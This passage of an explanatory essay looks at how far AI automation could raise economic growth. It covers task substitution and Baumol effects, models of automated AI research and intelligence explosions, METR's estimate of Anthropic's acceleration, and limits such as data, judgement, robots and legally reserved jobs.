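The tenfold figure applies if the people whose tasks AI takes over do no other work. If they all move to the remaining tasks, those tasks get ten times as many workers and output rises another tenfold. The table shows output as a multiple of its original level.

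| Tasks automated | σ = 0.5, workers stay put | σ = 0.5, all workers move | σ = 0.2, workers stay put | σ = 0.2, all workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 | 1.8 | 18 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 | 3.2 | 316 |

World income per person has risen somewhat more than tenfold since 1820. By that standard, automating 90% of tasks would be transformative even at σ = 0.2, if the displaced workers moved to the other 10%. The resulting 18-fold rise, spread over 20 years, would mean growth of about 15% a year. If no workers moved, the 1.8-fold rise would mean growth of 3% a year, which is about the usual rate for the world economy.

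Moving workers to the remaining tasks is therefore as important as automating the others, and much slower. An accountant needs years of training to become a nurse, and may never be a good one. Some of the remaining tasks may also need rare talents or licences.

Most of these gains don't require unlimited output from AI. At σ = 0.2, a tenfold increase in the output of the automated tasks brings nearly all of the 1.8-fold rise. After that, making AI better at tasks it can already do would add almost nothing, and only teaching it new ones would help.

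The same function reproduces Baumol's result. If automated tasks begin with 90% of all spending and their prices fall 10,000-fold relative to those of other tasks, then at σ = 0.5 their share drops to about 8%, and the tasks that people still do account for the other 92%.

### How easily can one task replace another?

Nobody has measured σ across all the tasks in an economy. The closest evidence concerns how easily firms replace labour with capital, such as machines and buildings. Sebastian Gechert and colleagues reviewed 121 studies of this in 2022. The published estimates averaged 0.9, but the team arrived at about 0.3 after correcting for publication bias and differences in method. That supports the idea of weak links, although replacing a worker with a machine isn't the same as replacing one task with another.

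σ is probably higher over decades than over months, because people find new ways to meet the same need. Even Baumol's quartet now has a substitute. A recording lets four musicians play to millions, and most people who listen to Beethoven today do so without paying anyone to perform. Video calls have replaced some business flights, and a town short of builders could order houses from a factory. Ramani and Wang's argument is strongest for needs that nothing else can meet, such as lifting a frail patient out of the bath.

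The calculation also keeps the list of unautomated tasks fixed, which is its most doubtful assumption. If AI could first automate the research that makes AI better, growth might take off before AI had automated the whole economy.

### Could AI research remove the other limits?

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026) argues that companies may automate AI research before most other work, because it takes place mainly on computers, has many clear measures of success and leaves detailed records inside the companies that want to automate it. Senior people from OpenAI and Anthropic helped write the paper, as did prominent academics who warn about AI's dangers. It cites Anthropic's estimate that AI completed 26% of the company's research and development with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March.

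OpenAI has enough chips to run an automated workforce equivalent to about 20 million researchers, if AI as good as an expert cost no more to run than today's models. The chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and a model uses about 500,000 tokens on a research task that takes a person a working day. Chan and colleagues consider anything from 2 million to 200 million researchers plausible.

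Even with so many researchers, progress might not stay fast, because new ideas get harder to find. The outcome depends on the returns to research effort, r, which is the number of times software quality doubles when research effort doubles. Software here means everything that improves AI except more or better chips. Once AI does all the research, better software also enlarges the workforce, because the same chips can run more AI researchers. Progress then speeds up if r is above 1, because each doubling of the workforce more than doubles software quality, and slows down if r is below 1.

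In the model that Chan and colleagues use, software quality A grows at a rate proportional to A^(λ−β), where λ measures how much adding researchers speeds up the work and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The ratio λ/β is called r. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill used historical data to estimate r at between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. Their average values are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, so each doubling of quality raises the growth rate by 31% and the next doubling takes 76% as long. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months. By then, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

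But r may well be below 1. The 90% intervals for two of the three areas extend below 1, to 0.38 and 0.73. If r were 0.73, each doubling would take about a fifth longer than the last, and the same nine doublings would take eight years instead of 17 months. The historical estimates also come from a period when computing power grew very quickly. Some of the progress attributed to new ideas may have come from bigger computers, which would make the estimates of r too high. But most estimates leave out improvements made after pretraining, which would make them too low.

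Several other shortages could slow an automated laboratory:

- **Computing power.** If experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited evidence suggests that better software can't cause runaway progress by itself. Researchers can already predict some large results from small experiments, but nobody knows how far that will work.
- **Data.** Programming and mathematics supply fast feedback, while a field such as biology may have to wait for slow and expensive experiments.
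- **Time.** A leading model can take three months or more to train, however quickly AI produces the next idea.
- **Tasks that resist automation.** Research has weak links too. If AI did 90% of it but people still had to choose every experiment, adding a million AI researchers might achieve little.

Chan and colleagues describe indirect evidence that weak links need not prevent acceleration if automation advances quickly enough, but they have no data on which research tasks would stay difficult. The calculation of a tenfold speed-up leaves out all four problems.

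### How much faster is Anthropic improving its models?

METR's assessment is the best outside evidence on whether AI is already speeding up AI research. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment from the company. It found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

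Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other reasonable ways to analyse the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help with research, but thinks other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

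Outsiders can't check the 80% figure, because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for it. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also unsure how to read it. Most of the public evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so it doesn't show that judgement or learning on the job is improving twice as fast.

Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling researchers' productivity, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Better models come from better methods and more computing power, so if computing power doesn't grow faster, methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Finding better methods takes both research labour and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of that speed-up, or about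 four to nine times. Cotra raises her estimate to about ten because the easy ideas run out sooner at the faster pace.

Anthropic staff informally report a twelvefold productivity gain from the company's internal models, which is surprisingly close to Cotra's figure. But people are often bad at judging their own productivity, and Cotra calls her figure very uncertain.

The amount of code supports a smaller gain. Anthropic's engineers contributed eight times as much code per engineer per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that the figure implies a more than twofold gain in a researcher's total output under each of several standard economic models, if the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues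 disagree.

OpenAI's agents still needed help with more than half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks they received in October, so a tenfold gain seems high. But a researcher who runs many agents at once can tolerate many failures, and the two companies may differ.

### Is the feedback loop strong enough to sustain itself?

AI research can speed up without the acceleration becoming self-sustaining. A weak feedback loop can raise the pace for a while, as long as companies keep adding people and chips. If the acceleration were self-sustaining, progress would keep getting faster even if the number of people and chips stopped growing.

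Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate how strong the loop would have to be. Ramani is one of the nine economists and researchers who wrote the paper, three years after his essay with Wang. They multiply three effects:

1. How much algorithms improve when research effort rises. They take this to be about 1, because both have roughly tripled each year.
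2. How much research effort rises when a model gains one point on the Epoch index.
3. How strongly better algorithms raise the index, which they put at about 6.5.

The loop sustains itself if the product exceeds 1, so each extra point must raise research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and surveyed Anthropic engineers reported a fourfold gain from using Claude, which works out to 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think even this is too high, because the engineers probably overestimated their gains, but they also think the effect of each extra point is rising.

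This comparison depends heavily on the size of the first effect, which nobody has measured well. If it were 1.4, close to the average value of r, the threshold would fall from 15% to 11%. At 1.9, the threshold would be 8%, so 9% would be enough. These substitutions are rough because the papers define research effort differently.

*Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) is more sceptical. Using the same model, Naam concludes that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself, "let alone run away". He expects very rapid progress by the standards of almost any other technology, but argues that each improvement takes more resources than the last and that companies may need better AI just to keep up the present pace.

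He also saw no sign of runaway acceleration when he wrote in September 2026, but METR's assessment, published later, has weakened that point. His main argument still holds, because one company's pace could double while it keeps buying chips even if the loop is too weak to sustain itself. If the pace doubles again over the next year without much faster growth in computing, Naam's estimate will be hard to defend.

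### What do AI researchers expect?

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could repeatedly improve itself, but 16 doubted explosive growth for technical reasons. Eleven named computing power as a possible limit and five named data. Fifteen distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder for AI. Two said the difficulty is telling good ideas from bad ones.

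Most researchers at leading AI companies saw a fairly clear path to automated research, while academics more often expected obstacles that would require new concepts. People in the companies had seen earlier objections fail and thought universities rewarded scepticism, while sceptics pointed out that companies have investors to impress. We can't tell from this sample who is right, because only 25 of the 182 people invited took part and Field and colleagues didn't choose them at random.

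AI has since reached some of the milestones. Several researchers described progress from tasks of an hour or two to research projects of 40 hours or more, and the best models have now reached that length on METR's software tests. The models still struggle with the judgement that many of the researchers expected to be hard.

The interviews also suggest that automated research could delay AI's effect on everyone else. Of the 20 people who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to reserve models that can do AI research for internal use, and a fifth expected companies to release them to the public. One researcher reasoned that $100,000 of computing might do work that would otherwise cost a company $1 million in researchers' pay, so selling that computing to customers could be a waste. Others said that companies need revenue to satisfy their investors.

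### Would faster AI research help with other work?

Even a self-sustaining acceleration in AI progress might be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the abilities that improve algorithms from the broader ones that raise economic output. AI could get rapidly better at programming, mathematics and other easily checked work, and so at improving itself, while making ordinary progress at work such as managing a hospital.

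Acceleration could also stop after a spurt. If training has two stages that use equal amounts of computing and AI eliminates the computing needed for one, the total falls by half. AI can't reduce it further without improving the other stage. Some of the tasks that AI does best also have limited room for improvement. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can't become more than twice as efficient.

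However, some of the limits on other work are problems in AI research. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a system trained to raise benchmark scores might discover methods that learn from far fewer examples and keep learning while in use. One such discovery could help with both scarce data and learning on the job. Better algorithms would also close Davidson's gap in effective compute sooner.

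Research can't remove every limit this quickly. Chan and colleagues point out that even AI far beyond human ability would have to wait for experiments, supply chains and regulators. For example, a better design for a robot hand is useful only after a factory has built the hands.

### Which jobs would people keep anyway?

People would keep some jobs even if AI could do every task in them. Chess programs have been stronger than any human for about twenty years, but professional players still earn a living because audiences want to watch people compete. Audiences also want to watch human athletes and stage actors. Many worshippers will want a human priest, and many parents a human nanny.

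The law reserves other jobs for people, including those of judges, jurors and legislators. Some jobs also require a person who can be held accountable, such as the auditor who signs a company's accounts or the engineer who certifies a bridge. A court can fine these people, ban them from their profession or send them to prison.

Jobs that survive because people prefer humans to do them, such as professional chess, would rarely slow growth, since other work doesn't depend on them. As other things became cheaper, people might spend most of their income on human company and performance, and Baumol's mechanism would then lower the measured growth rate. But that slowdown would reflect how people chose to spend their new wealth, and medicine, energy and transport could still change as much as they did in the industrial revolution.

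A legally required check can limit how much AI speeds up work. Suppose an engineer spends 38 hours designing a bridge and two hours checking and signing the plans. If AI did the design, the engineer could approve 20 times as many bridges as before. If a proper check took 20 hours, the engineer could approve only twice as many. If the engineer signed without a serious check, the requirement would cause almost no delay and would mainly preserve the engineer's job.

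Such rules can change, and countries or companies that relax them may gain an advantage. Insurers might also take on liability for AI's mistakes. But governments often keep rules that protect powerful professions, and public opposition can slow AI development. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American data-centre projects cancelled in the first three months of 2026 after local resistance.

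Reserved jobs differ just as much in how many people they could employ. A country needs only a limited number of judges and legislators, but demand for carers, teachers and performers could grow a lot if people became richer and still preferred humans. That preference might therefore preserve more employment than the law does, though the law is more likely to slow growth.

### What would each limit hold back?

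The table shows what each limit would do if it lasted.

| Lasting limit | Would it block AI research? | Would it block growth in the wider economy? |
|---|---|---|
| Few records of some kinds of work | No | Partly |
| Weakness at the top of the skill range | Possibly | Mostly not |
| Poor judgement | Partly | Partly |
| Clumsy or expensive robots | No, apart from building chips and data centres | Largely |
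| No learning on the job | Probably not | Partly |

**Physical work** is the clearest example of a limit that would not slow AI research, because a model can improve another model without doing physical work. If physical tasks made up half the economy and AI supplied unlimited amounts of everything else, output would rise two- to fourfold at σ = 0.5 and 1.2- to 2.4-fold at σ = 0.2, depending on how many workers moved into physical work. That would be a huge change, but well short of the tenfold rise since 1820. Faster research could produce better robots, but factories would need time to make them. If there were a million capable robots and the number doubled every year, it would take ten years to reach a billion.

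**Scarce data** would also slow the wider economy more than it would slow AI research. AI companies can record their own researchers and run experiments whenever they need more examples. A negotiator's private conversations are much harder to replace, unless data from other tasks can substitute for them, as Farboodi and colleagues' model allows. But a shortage of data for all models would slow both research and the economy.

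The inability to **learn on the job** matters less inside an AI company, where agents can reread the code, than in an office where nobody has written down how things are done. People would keep many jobs in such offices, so the whole economy would benefit more slowly. Automated AI research may be able to remove this limit faster than the others, because it is partly a problem of algorithms.

A limit on **top-level skill** could have the opposite effect. Most economic output comes from ordinary practitioners, so AI that matched a good professional could transform the economy without matching the best. Research may depend more on exceptional people. Chan and colleagues warn that even a huge number of mediocre researchers might not replace one genius. AI's results in mathematics show that it can outperform the best people at one kind of research, but a breakthrough in AI might depend on asking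 a question nobody has thought to ask.

**Judgement** is the limit most likely to affect both AI research and the work of companies and governments. Computing power for experiments is scarce, so a laboratory with a million AI researchers would still have to decide which few of their ideas to test. There is some evidence that AI can help with this. Cunningham and colleagues report an Anthropic comparison in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models from 2025. Those decisions were made within existing projects, and are easier to score than a choice of research direction for the next five years. If people still had to choose the direction, AI research could go no faster than they could evaluate the AI's proposals. Companies and governments would face the same delay whenever they had to choose between plans written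 by AI.
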